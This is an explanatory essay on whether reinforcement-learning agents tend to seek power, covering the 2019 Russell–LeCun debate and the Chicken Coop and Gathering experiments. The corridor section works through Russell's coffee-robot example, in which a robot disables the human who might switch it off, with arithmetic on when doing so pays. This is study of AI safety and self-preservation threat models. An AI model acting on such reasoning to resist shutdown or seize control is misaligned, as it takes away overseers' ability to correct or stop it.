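# What emergent dominance in multi-agent reinforcement learning shows about instrumental power-seeking

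## The claim that power-seeking arises by default, and what an experiment could show

Emergent dominance in multi-agent reinforcement learning occurs when artificial agents that learn in a shared environment develop lasting patterns of attack, exclusion or deference, although nobody gave them a drive to dominate. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. In the multi-agent form, several agents learn at once and affect one another's rewards. The agents range from small neural networks that move around a grid to systems built on large language models. AI safety researchers follow these experiments because they bear on instrumental power-seeking, which means pursuing power (the ability to achieve many different goals) because it helps to obtain something else. Some of these researchers expect capable AI to seek power by default, while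 others think this expectation comes from confusing machines with animals.

### An evolved drive or a useful means

In *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an essay for Popular Science, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued that fear of a robot uprising confuses intelligence with motivation. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which is a competition, so human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. A system that engineers design has no such history and need not have those goals. Pinker had earlier written in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

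Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador took the same position in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They wrote that intelligence no more generates a drive for domination than horns do. They argued that animals need a survival instinct because they evolved by natural selection, but that AI systems did not evolve this way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They supported this with examples from other species. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though competing males sometimes fight over access to females. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance-seeking is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence.

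The elephants show that intelligence is not enough to produce dominance, since the two sexes presumably differ little in it. But the males also compete for something that one can gain only if another has less. Evolution tied the hormone and this contest together, so comparing the sexes cannot separate their effects. Artificial agents have no hormones, so an experimenter can keep the contest and leave out the evolved drive. If dominance still appears, the contest was enough to produce it.

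The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a recent version of the evolved-drive argument in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026). He argues that AI systems will not develop selfishness or a wish to survive unless people let them evolve through blind natural selection. He is answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who believes that competition between AI developers already amounts to such selection. Boudry thinks domestication is the better comparison, because designers decide which systems "reproduce" and they pick friendly and obedient ones. But animal breeders have produced fighting cocks as well as lapdogs, and RL likewise strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Whether it yields docile agents depends on what the designers reward and on what other behaviour helps agents earn that reward.

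The opposing camp starts from that last possibility. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), as two theses. His orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Pinker and LeCun agree with this, which is close to their own point about intelligence and motivation, but they dispute his instrumental convergence thesis. That thesis holds that certain intermediate aims are convergent, meaning that reaching them makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for very many possible goals and in very many circumstances. Bostrom inferred that intelligent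 agents of many kinds will probably pursue these aims.

Staying in operation is the clearest candidate for an instrumental goal. Others are acquiring resources, gathering information, improving one's own reasoning and keeping one's final goals from being altered. The philosopher Christian Tarsney observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that neither Omohundro nor Bostrom used the word "power" much. Later writers did, because most or all of these goals are ways of being able to do more. On this view, a goal and some competence at choosing means are enough to lead an agent to seek power, without any instinct for domination.

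### The exchange of 2019

The two camps argued in a public comment thread under LeCun's announcement of the article. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, described a toy world in which a robot earns reward only by fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. The robot's best strategy then includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it hatred, emotions or a survival instinct. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation.

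LeCun said that he understood the argument but thought it irrelevant outside a fantasy world. He argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stay switched on. In his view, designers would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and rather incompetent not to leave themselves a way to add terms later. He saw no reason why people would omit such safeguards when they do not build cars without brakes. He added that any machine can be physically attacked, and that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win if it had similar computing resources.

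Zador objected to the word "optimal", arguing that killing people is a risky plan for a robot of limited strength because it invites retaliation. An all-powerful robot would have countless other plans that work equally well, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch. Russell replied that the solution follows mathematically from the world as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent. A researcher who counted only attacks would miss the forcefield, which hurts nobody but increases the robot's control over its own future at people's expense.

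LeCun's brakes contradict Omohundro less directly than they seem to, because Omohundro described tendencies that are present *unless* somebody counteracts them, and LeCun was saying that somebody will. The two disagree about how hard that is. Russell pointed to Facebook, which had maximised clicks for years, in his view the wrong objective for a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun found the same episode reassuring because the company saw the bad effects and changed the objective.

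LeCun came closer to a testable prediction when he wrote that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". Otherwise, he argued, non-social animals such as orangutans would show domination too. Orangutans are weak evidence, since an animal that lives mostly alone may have little to gain by dominating others. But the general claim is a good one to test, because an experimenter can reward an agent for one goal and measure how strongly it pursues another that only helps it reach the first.

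Pinker and Russell debated the question again the next year on the Future of Life Institute podcast, in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). Pinker denied that intelligent systems must work for their own survival. His iPhone does nothing to resist running out of power, and a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. The phone is a weak example because it doesn't plan towards any goal. The bee is a better one, but it can support either side, because natural selection favoured the colony's survival and the bee's self-preservation gives way to that end. Russell answered that no serious thinker he knew of was worried about a "will to dominance", and that his own concern was optimisation. Giving a machine many goals instead of one still amounts to giving it a ranking of possible futures, and an optimiser will tend to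 push whatever the ranking leaves out to extreme values. He was describing a failure mode, not making a forecast. He did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, in part because people would probably get early warnings.

### A robot in a corridor

Russell's example is small enough to write out in full, and doing so introduces most of the terms used in the experiments. The robot starts at the left end of a corridor of eleven square cells, and a coffee machine stands at the right end, ten steps away. The corridor is a very simple gridworld, a small simulated world of cells in which an agent moves step by step. Reaching the coffee machine brings a reward of 1 and ends the trial, and nothing else brings any reward.

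The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In most modern work, a neural network stores this rule. At the start of training the policy is mostly random, so the robot moves back and forth until it reaches the machine by chance. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to reward somewhat more likely, and after many trials the robot walks to the right.

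How much the robot gains by hurrying depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *t*. At the start of the walk, the coffee is worth about 0.90 if γ = 0.99, but only about 0.11 if γ = 0.8, which makes the robot short-sighted.

Now add a person who at every step switches the robot off with a probability of 1 in 100, and put Russell's button in the first cell. Pressing takes one step, works at once and removes the risk. A robot that walks straight to the machine survives all ten steps with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, so its expected discounted reward is 0.904 × γ¹⁰. A robot that presses first is certain of its coffee, one step later, and can expect γ¹¹. Pressing is therefore better whenever γ is above 0.904:

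| Discount factor | Walk straight | Press, then walk | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.895 | press |
| 0.8 | 0.097 | 0.086 | walk |

Pressing is the better policy when γ > (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the risk at each step and *n* is the number of steps in the walk. Russell's "however small" is strictly true only at γ = 1, when delay does not reduce the value of the reward. At any lower γ, some risks are too small to justify the extra step. Longer tasks lower the threshold for γ. With a 1% risk per step over a hundred steps, pressing is better for any γ above about 0.37. Far-sighted agents with long tasks therefore have the most to gain from disabling whoever might interrupt them.

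Both of LeCun's replies hold in the corridor. The trial ends when the robot gets the coffee, so the robot has no reason to stay on afterwards, as he said. If the trial continued and the machine kept pouring, the robot would have a reason to stay on for each new cup. A safeguard term also works. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 for touching the button makes the straight walk best again. The designer can add this penalty easily because the corridor has only one button, in a known place, but Russell worries about worlds where nobody can list all the buttons.

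The arithmetic so far has been about the best policy, which training may not find. A robot that walks without pressing the button gets its coffee nine times in ten. Unless it happens to press the button first on enough successful trials for the improvement to show, its policy may settle on walking. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) likewise proves theorems about optimal policies, using a formal measure of power called POWER, and leaves the step to learned policies for future work.

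A second robot complicates this further. Suppose the machine gives one cup per trial and each robot can block the other's way. The cup is then a contested resource, meaning that one agent can have more of it only if another has less. Early in training, the second robot wanders about, and the first gains nothing by blocking it. Once the second has learned to head for the machine, blocking it helps the first get the cup. If the second then learns to hang back whenever the first is near, the first can stop blocking and simply walk up to the machine. If this pattern of one robot taking the cup and the other yielding is stable, it is a dominance relationship. All such relationships in a group together make up its dominance hierarchy, or pecking order.

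The rules of the corridor stayed the same throughout, but each robot's policy is part of the other's environment. Whenever one robot learns something, the other's environment changes, and a policy that was best a thousand trials ago may now be a poor one. Which of two identical robots ends up dominant could also depend on which one happened to find the coffee first, so a single training run is weak evidence about what such training usually produces.

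### A weak, a middle and a strong claim

The phrase "AI will seek power by default" covers claims of very different strength. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* criticizes the 2019 thread for lacking formal grounding. It argues that the participants should have debated how likely power-seeking is to be optimal, or how likely agents are to learn it, depending on the threat one has in mind. These are separate questions that require different evidence.

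The weak claim is that power is useful for most goals an agent might have. Testing it doesn't require training agents. The corridor arithmetic tests it for one goal in one world, and a mathematician can try to test it for many goals and many worlds at once. Trained agents can illustrate the claim, but they test it only indirectly, since they may fail to find a use of power that exists. Philosophers still disagree about how generally the claim holds. Someone can accept it and still agree with LeCun on everything else.

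The middle claim is that agents produced by ordinary training will tend to seek power, including in situations where nobody trained them to. This is an empirical claim, and LeCun's remark about weak instrumental drives amounts to denying it. One agent that seizes a resource shows only that such behaviour can happen. To establish a tendency, an experiment would have to measure how often it happens over repeated runs with different rewards, environments and learning methods, and test whether it carries over to situations absent from training. Agents that don't seek power are evidence against the claim, provided they were competent enough to see the advantage in it.

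The strong claim is that capable AI systems will by default seek enough power to disempower people. Tarsney sets out the further premises needed to reach this claim from convergence. They are that it is hard to be confident, before deploying an agent, that training has removed its tendency to seek power, and that an agent with superhuman capabilities that values power as a means poses a catastrophic risk to humanity. Tarsney does not defend the whole argument, and he is unsure whether reliable alignment (giving AI agents the goals people intend them to have) will turn out to be difficult. A gridworld experiment cannot establish these premises, because a gridworld contains no people to disempower and its agents are capable of very little. It can affect the strong claim only by making the middle claim it depends on more or less credible.

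Whether the claims apply also depends on the kind of AI system. In 2019 LeCun objected that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their task with no regard to the objective. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for autonomous machines, he said, "we are arguing about the sex of angels" (quoted in The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots*, 2019). His point about autonomy is now dated. By 2025 Tarsney was describing language-model agents, systems built on a pretrained language model that receive an objective in ordinary words, draw up a plan, carry it out and revise it as results come in. These differ greatly from a network trained only in a corridor, because they have already learned from human text, which includes a great deal about power and about why one should not grab it.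 Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers whom Tarsney cites, argue that language agents are easier to align reliably than RL agents. If they are right, results from small RL agents may overstate the danger from language-model agents. Even if they are wrong, the results do not automatically transfer.

### Three questions for each experiment

The evidence that a case of dominance among trained agents provides about the middle claim depends on details of the set-up that are easy to overlook. Three questions identify these details.

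1. Did the designers reward the dominant behaviour itself, or was it only useful for obtaining reward? If two coffee robots earn points for shoving each other, their shoving tells an observer about the scoring and nothing about convergence. If they earn points only for coffee, shoving is instrumental. Many experiments lie somewhere between, because the reward sits on the contested resource itself. A robot paid for each cup, in a world with too few cups, has been given a goal that already sets it against its neighbour. Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of final goals, and the more closely the reward is tied to the thing in dispute, the narrower the range that the experiment samples.

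2. Did an equally rewarding alternative exist that the agent passed over? Where excluding the other robot is the only way to get coffee, a competent learner will exclude it, and the result shows competence in a harsh world. Zador's objection to Russell was that a problem can have many solutions and that people fix on the violent one. An experiment can test this by offering a peaceful route that pays as well, such as taking turns at a machine that refills quickly enough for two. Agents that still fight have learned something that the reward alone does not explain. One has to check that the peaceful route was also within reach of the learning process, because turn-taking requires two agents to change their behaviour together, while blocking requires only one.

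3. Did the behaviour persist outside the training situation? Here the researcher changes the world after training and watches. Suppose the second robot is gone, or coffee has become plentiful, and the first robot goes on guarding the doorway. Its policy then contains a habit that has outlived its use, rather like the evolved drives of Pinker's primates. Suppose instead that the robot enters an unfamiliar building, where control of some new bottleneck would help it, and takes control without any further training. That would be evidence of a more general tendency to seek power, which is what the middle claim requires. A robot that does neither may have learned a sequence of moves suited to one corridor, however ruthless the moves looked there.

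## Chicken Coop: pecking orders among agents rewarded for winning contests

If a contest is enough to produce dominance, dominance should appear in a simulated world that contains only a contest. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) built such a world, named Chicken Coop, and trained small groups of RL agents in it (*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*).

The Chicken Coop research borrows its terms from the study of animals. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) recounts how Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe began at age ten to record which hens pecked which, and in 1922 published his finding that the hens in a flock could be ranked by which others they could peck. Biologists have since found such hierarchies in nearly all animal societies. They treat dominance as a relationship between two animals, so an agent can be dominant without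 having a domineering character.

### The game

Chicken is an old game for two players, each of whom chooses hawk (press the claim) or dove (yield). Rachum and colleagues gave it these rewards:

| | The other plays dove | The other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Play dove** | 0 | −2 |
| **Play hawk** | 5 | −10 |

In game theory notation, the four rewards are T = 5 for a hawk that meets a dove, R = 0 for two doves, S = −2 for a dove that meets a hawk and P = −10 for two hawks. Any rewards with T > R > S > P make a game of Chicken. If one player always plays hawk and the other always plays dove, neither can gain by changing only its own choice, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The game has two such equilibria, one favouring each player.

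Chicken Coop extends the game to a group of agents, six in most experiments. In each episode, the program pairs the agents at random, and each pair plays one round. An agent observes only its opponent's identity, a number from 0 to 5. It cannot see how that opponent played before or how the other pairs are playing. The agents have no bodies, so none is bigger or stronger than another.

Rachum and colleagues gave each agent its own neural network and trained the networks with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). This RL algorithm makes an action more likely when it earned more reward than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. The policies update after every 512 episodes, during which each agent meets every other agent about a hundred times. They trained 300 populations this way and never mixed them, so that each could develop its own pecking order.

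The paper defines an agent's aggressiveness as the share of rounds in which it plays hawk. The rapport of two agents is the absolute difference between their aggressiveness towards each other, so high rapport means that one is much more aggressive than the other. Two agents are in a dominance relationship if their rapport exceeds 0.55. A pair in which one agent plays hawk 80% of the time and the other 20% meets this threshold, but a pair at 70% and 30% does not.

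### Why identical agents become unequal

The rewards alone explain much of what happened. The following arithmetic uses the values that Rachum and colleagues chose but is not in their paper.

Suppose an opponent plays hawk with probability *q*. Playing dove against it earns −2*q* on average, and playing hawk earns 5 − 15*q*. The two are equal when *q* = 5/13, or about 38%. If both agents play hawk at exactly this rate, neither can gain by changing, so the game has a third equilibrium in which the agents are equals. Both do poorly in it, earning about −0.77 each per round on average, and in about 15% of rounds both play hawk and each loses 10.

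It is also unstable. If one agent plays hawk slightly more often than 5/13 (about 38%) of the time, the other does better by yielding more often, which makes hawk more profitable for the first. Any small difference therefore grows until one agent always plays hawk and the other always yields. Untrained agents that choose roughly at random both start above 38%, so both first learn to back off, and the one that backs off less is likely to end up dominant.

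Once the relationship has settled, the dominant agent earns 5 per round and the subordinate −2, for a total of 3. Two doves earn a total of 0, and two equals in the unstable equilibrium lose about 1.5 between them. The group earns more under inequality here because T + S is larger than 2R, but this isn't true of every game of Chicken. With R = 2, the game would still be Chicken and have the same two stable outcomes, but two doves would earn 4 between them, more than a dominant agent and its subordinate.

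An agent that dominates *k* of the five others earns −2 + 7*k*/5 per round on average:

| Agents dominated | Share of rounds as hawk | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −2.0 |
| 1 | 20% | −0.6 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 100% | 5.0 |

In a group with a strict ranking, five of the six agents are better off than they would be as equals in the unstable equilibrium. Only the bottom agent is worse off, and it can't do better by changing only its own strategy, because playing hawk against opponents who always play hawk turns a loss of 2 into a loss of 10.

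### The orders that emerged

The trained agents behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Each population converged to a stable hierarchy, and the agents' aggressiveness settled at roughly evenly spaced levels. Rachum and colleagues counted 248 distinct hierarchies among the 300 populations, and none occurred more than three times. Of the 248, 231 were linear, with each agent dominating everyone below it, and 17 contained cycles, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

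No hierarchy occurred more than three times, so the 17 cyclic ones account for at most 51 of the 300 populations, and at least 249 must have been linear. That many would be very surprising if each pair settled its relationship independently. Six agents form fifteen pairs, and each pair can go either way, which gives 32,768 possible hierarchies. Only 720 of these, or 2.2%, are linear, so if the pairs were independent and equally likely to go either way, about seven of the 300 populations would have been linear.

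Each agent's rank, however, looks like pure luck. If each cyclic hierarchy occurred once, 283 populations were linear, and 283 random draws from the 720 possible linear orders would give about 234 different ones. The actual number was 231. Schjelderup-Ebbe had already noted that luck often decides which hen dominates another, although strength also mattered. Agents in Chicken Coop have no strength, so luck alone is enough to decide their ranks.

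Rachum and colleagues next tested whether the agents needed to recognise one another. They replaced the opponent's number with a random one in a set share of rounds, from none to all in steps of 10%, and trained ten populations at each level. Rapport rose gradually with the accuracy of recognition. Under the game's payoffs, agents that cannot tell each other apart could still become unequal. For example, six agents would be in a stable arrangement if two always played hawk and four always played dove. But the two hawks would fight whenever they met, and the four doves would never establish an order among themselves. A complete pecking order requires an agent to press one opponent and yield to another, so it must be able to tell them apart.

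### How two agents can teach an order to four

In another experiment, Rachum and colleagues put some agents from a trained population in a new group with untrained ones, then trained the newcomers. They compared the hierarchy among the newcomers with the hierarchy among the agents that had held the same numbers in the original population. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median group reproduced 80% of the relationships between newcomers, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

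They attribute this to enforcement by experienced agents. An experienced agent keeps playing hawk against the numbers it used to dominate, so a newcomer with one of those numbers loses 10 whenever it plays hawk, and learns to yield. This explains the relationships between newcomers and experienced agents, but the measure excludes those. It leaves unexplained why two newcomers who had never met the original agents would sort themselves into the old order.

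The likely answer, an inference that Rachum and colleagues did not test, also accounts for the many linear hierarchies. Each agent uses one network against all its opponents. When success against one opponent strengthens hawk, the update changes weights that also affect play against the others, so the agent becomes somewhat bolder towards everyone. Suppose an experienced agent ranked between the places that two newcomers now hold in the old order. It yields to the higher-placed newcomer, which learns to press, and presses the lower-placed one, which learns to yield. If these lessons carry over when the newcomers meet each other, the old order reappears. When neither of the experienced agents ranked between them, the newcomers receive the same lessons, so those lessons do not distinguish one from the other.

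This account predicts how faithfully the hierarchy is passed on. In a linear hierarchy, two randomly chosen experienced agents separate half of the newcomer pairs on average. If all the separated pairs recovered their old relationship and the rest settled theirs at random, the average fidelity would be 75%, close to the 80% that Rachum and colleagues measured. An agent that learned about each opponent entirely separately could not have passed on the hierarchy.

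Biologists call a similar pattern in animals the winner and loser effects. Winning a fight makes an animal more likely to win its next one, and losing makes it less likely. Strauss and colleagues note that these effects may not be enough to produce the linear hierarchies of many species, and that animals also respond to fights among their group-mates. Chicken Coop agents cannot watch other contests, so the most plausible explanation for their hierarchies is that experience with one opponent carries over to the next. Researchers could test this by replacing each network with a table that has a separate entry for every opponent. If the explanation is right, most hierarchies should then contain cycles, and newcomers should reproduce the old order no better than chance.

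### Hens, mice and agents

Rachum and colleagues also compared their agents with real animals, but these comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments. The hen data came from fourteen groups of four white Leghorns that biologists had watched for two days. They plotted average aggressiveness by rank for the hens and for the agents, and found that individuals in both cases tended to keep their positions, whether high or low. But they had sorted the agents by rank and left out the populations with cycles. As the table above shows, aggressiveness in any linear hierarchy in Chicken Coop changes in even steps when the agents are sorted this way, so the plot was almost certain to look as it did.

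Rachum and colleagues compared twenty groups of twelve male mice, observed for 22 days, with thirty trained populations of twelve agents. They measured how often each rank belonged to a single individual and how often it fell inside a cycle. Among both mice and agents, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. Here too the similarity is partly built in. The smallest possible cycle takes up three neighbouring ranks, so among twelve ranks it has ten possible positions. Only one of these includes the top rank, while three include any given rank in the middle. Rachum and colleagues had also chosen the learning rate for this comparison to make the agents resemble the mice as closely as possible.

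The same vocabulary and measures apply to hens, mice and neural networks, but the comparisons are little evidence that the same causes are at work in all three.

### Models in which aggression evolves

Biologists had produced hierarchies in simulated animals long before Chicken Coop. In DomWorld, which Charlotte Hemelrijk developed to study groups of primates, agents do not learn from reward. Fixed rules determine whether an agent attacks or flees, and the modellers wrote the winner and loser effects into those rules. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022), in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, used DomWorld to ask whether these effects and the animals' positions in space are enough to make hierarchies as linear as real ones. DomWorld shows that simple local rules can produce a hierarchy, but its agents fight because the modellers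 programmed them to.

A closer parallel is SocDom, a model published in 2021 by the Stockholm zoologist Olof Leimar. Its simulated animals learn by reinforcement whom to attack and whom to yield to, and natural selection adjusts how they learn. Leimar and Bshary (2022) added injuries and the risk of death in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*. Their animals differ in fighting ability and get a rough impression of an opponent's ability before they act. Each generation contained 2,000 groups of eight, and the winners left more offspring. Stable hierarchies formed in every case Leimar and Bshary examined, and most pairs settled their relationship in their first contest. Better fighters tended to rank higher.

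One of the evolving traits is a reward that an animal perceives for the aggressive act itself, even when it gains nothing, which makes this a very pure form of evolved drive. In a second 2022 paper, *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, Leimar and Bshary reported that the trait's average strength ranged from 0.57 to 0.95 across six conditions. The average was highest where animals competed only with members of their own group, and lowest where they competed with the whole population and injuries also made them worse parents.

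These models fit one part of the evolved-drive argument from Pinker, LeCun and Zador, because selection on animals that compete for offspring produces a taste for aggression. Chicken Coop contradicts the other part, that dominance depends on such a taste, because its agents form hierarchies without it. The two models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much the drive adds. A cleaner test would be to fix the perceived reward for aggression at zero in SocDom and measure what remains of the hierarchy.

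McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, explain why selection can favour biased learners. In their simplest example, five individuals repeatedly choose one of two options, and each earns one point for each other individual who chose the opposite option. If all choose at random, each earns 2 points per round on average. If one individual always chooses the second option while the other four learn from their rewards, the learners come to choose that option only a third of the time. This leaves the less crowded option to the individual that never switches, which then earns 8/3 points per round on average.

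Earlier work by the same group found that in games such as hawk–dove, the biologists' version of Chicken, selection leads animals to overvalue what they gain from the less cooperative action. An animal with this bias is harder to discourage, and its opponents learn to give way. In this way, a useful means of influencing others can become a drive. The symmetric example also shows that learning can make individuals behave differently from one another in a game with no aggressive option.

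A Chicken Coop agent influences its opponents in the same way, because every time it plays hawk it makes yielding more attractive to them. PPO doesn't credit the agent for this influence, because it strengthens an action according to the reward that follows in the same episode, and each episode lasts one round.

### Dominance as a form of cooperation

Rachum and colleagues presented their hierarchies as potentially useful, not as a warning. Their work belongs to cooperative AI, which looks for institutions that would help artificial agents work together, such as voting, auctions and reputation. They regard dominance hierarchies as an older institution of the same kind. Two animals that both know who will win can skip the fight, and the researchers hope that groups of artificial agents could avoid damaging conflict in the same way and fit more easily into human organisations.

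The arithmetic supports them on the cost of conflict. In a settled hierarchy two hawks rarely meet, and a pair gains 3 points per round, while equals in the unstable equilibrium would lose about 1.5. But with R = 2, the payoffs would still push the agents into a hierarchy even though it would leave the group poorer than general peace. Whether a hierarchy helps the group therefore has to be worked out for each case.

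They also suggest combining such agents with large pretrained models and giving the group real tasks. People might find the group's decisions easier to interpret, because they would recognise the mixture of rivalry and shared purpose from their own lives. The researchers hypothesise that such agents might also be more corrigible, meaning more open to correction by people, but they offer no experiment for either suggestion. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2025) later published the work in workshop proceedings under the same title, with an abstract that makes the same claims about the hierarchies themselves.

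The agents' deference gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis about correction. A subordinate in Chicken Coop yields because its opponent plays hawk. If the opponent began to play hawk in fewer than 5 of 13 rounds, the subordinate would again earn more reward by playing hawk than by yielding, and if it were still learning, it would tend to rise in rank. In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to a different one. An AI system that had learned to defer to people in this way would defer only as long as people kept up the pressure.

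### Whether the agents sought power

The most obvious objection to reading Chicken Coop as power-seeking is that its agents are rewarded directly for winning the contested resource. The payoff table gives 5 points for playing hawk against a dove, and the agents have no other way to earn anything. They have no separate goal for which control could be a means, as Russell's coffee robot did. Bostrom's convergence thesis also covers very many goals, while every agent here has the same goal of winning.

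The names of the actions make the behaviour look more sinister than it is. The same table could describe two carts that meet at a narrow bridge. If both drive on, they crash. If both wait, neither gets anywhere, and if only one waits, it loses a little time. Agents trained on this version would learn the same policies, and most observers would say they had worked out who has right of way.

The agents have no peaceful alternative that would earn them as many points. Two doves score nothing, and either could gain 5 points by switching to hawk. Taking turns would be fairer and produce the same total, at an average of 1.5 points each per round. But the agents have no memory of the last round and no shared signal for whose turn it is, so a settled inequality is the best a pair can achieve given what they can observe.

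The short episodes matter just as much. The robot in the corridor pressed the button to protect a later reward. An episode of Chicken Coop has no later reward, so the discount factor of 0.99 has no effect. High rank does bring an agent more reward over the course of training, but the policy cannot take this into account, so no agent accepts a loss now to be feared later.

The same algorithm produces as much submission as dominance. In each of a population's fifteen relationships, one agent learned to press and the other to yield, and in a linear hierarchy the four middle agents do both. If PPO training gave agents a general tendency to dominate, the bottom agent would be hard to explain. All six agents learned the best reply to the others' behavior, which for the bottom agent was to yield to everyone. The transfer to newcomers is not evidence of a general tendency either, because it kept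 the same game, rewards and six numbers.

Defenders of the power-seeking interpretation can answer that a stable order arose even though nobody gave the agents a drive for status or a bonus for rank. The designers rewarded wins and punished fights, but they did not tell any agent which opponents to press and which to yield to. This is a fair reply to anyone who believes that pecking orders need hormones or a history of natural selection. It adds little support to the middle claim, that ordinary training produces agents that tend to seek power, because the designers rewarded pressing a claim from the start.

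Rachum and colleagues mention an extension that would come closer to testing that claim. They suggest that opponent-shaping algorithms, which take into account how an agent's behaviour will change what the others learn, could lead to "second-order dominance-seeking strategies", in which an agent acts so that others come to place it at a high rank. Such an agent might accept several fights at −10 each because they would teach an opponent to yield for the rest of training. It would then be giving up reward to gain control over others because of what that control could bring later, which no agent in the original game could do.

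## Gathering and Wolfpack: aggression that earns no reward of its own

In Chicken Coop, playing hawk was the only way to earn points, and each episode ended before an agent could gain anything more from controlling another. A game can test whether agents attack as a means to something else only if the attack itself earns nothing and the game continues long enough afterwards for the attack to help. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, introduced such a game, called Gathering. The paper compared it with Wolfpack, a hunting game in which agents can gain by working together.

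### An attack worth nothing in itself

In Gathering, two agents move around a gridworld that contains a patch of apples. An agent that reaches an apple earns 1 point, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove an agent from the game for a set time, which Leibo and colleagues call tagging. The shooter earns no points for tagging and the target loses none, so the only possible reason to tag is to compete for the apples.

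Both agents learned by deep Q-learning. In this method, a neural network estimates for every action how much discounted reward will follow if the agent takes it now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the algorithm corrects the estimate by this rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *s* is what the agent observed, *a* the action it took, *r* the reward it received, *s′* what it observed next, and α the learning rate. γ max Q(s′, a′) is the discounted value of the best action in the new situation.

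Tagging gets its value from that term. The shot that removes a rival has *r* = 0, but it leaves the agent alone with the apples. If the network has learned that more apples follow from there, some of their value passes back to the shot. With repetition, it passes further back to the first hit and to the turn that brought the rival into the line of fire. If having the apples alone is worth no more than sharing them, the agent gains nothing by tagging.

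The agents were very simple by today's standards. Each saw a coloured image of the cells around it and chose one of eight actions, including firing. Each agent's network had two hidden layers of 32 units, or about 34,000 weights if every layer connects fully to the next. Each agent treated the other as part of the environment and did not reason about what it was learning. At first the agents acted at random, so they fired on about one step in eight. The share of random actions then fell to a tenth. Training lasted 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps.

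### Scarcity and removal time

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged agent was out of the game. They measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both agents were in play. Trained agents were highly aggressive when apples were scarce and removals were long, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's firing rate changed with learning, it almost always rose. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for general readers, describes agents that coexisted peacefully while there were enough apples and started tagging each other as the supply shrank.

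The measure counts all shots, including misses. When apples are scarce, an agent spends much of its time waiting for them and loses no reward by firing while it waits, so some of the increase could be idle shooting. Idle shooting less easily explains the effect of removal time, because a longer removal makes a hit more valuable without slowing apple growth.

An example, with numbers not from the paper, shows why these conditions matter. Suppose apples arrive at 0.5 per step and an agent can collect at most 0.5 per step. Two agents that share equally get 0.25 each. Tagging the other agent takes 10 steps, during which the shooter collects nothing and loses 2.5 apples. The rival is then gone for 25 steps, and the shooter collects an extra 0.25 per step, a gain of 6.25.

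Discounting changes the balance because the cost comes first. Changing the supply of apples changes it too:

| Apples per step | Discount factor | Gain from tagging | Cost of tagging | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 (no discounting) | 6.25 | 2.5 | tag |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 2.4 | tag |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | collect |
| 0.75 | 1 (no discounting) | 3.1 | 3.8 | collect |
| 1.0 | 1 (no discounting) | 0 | 5.0 | collect |

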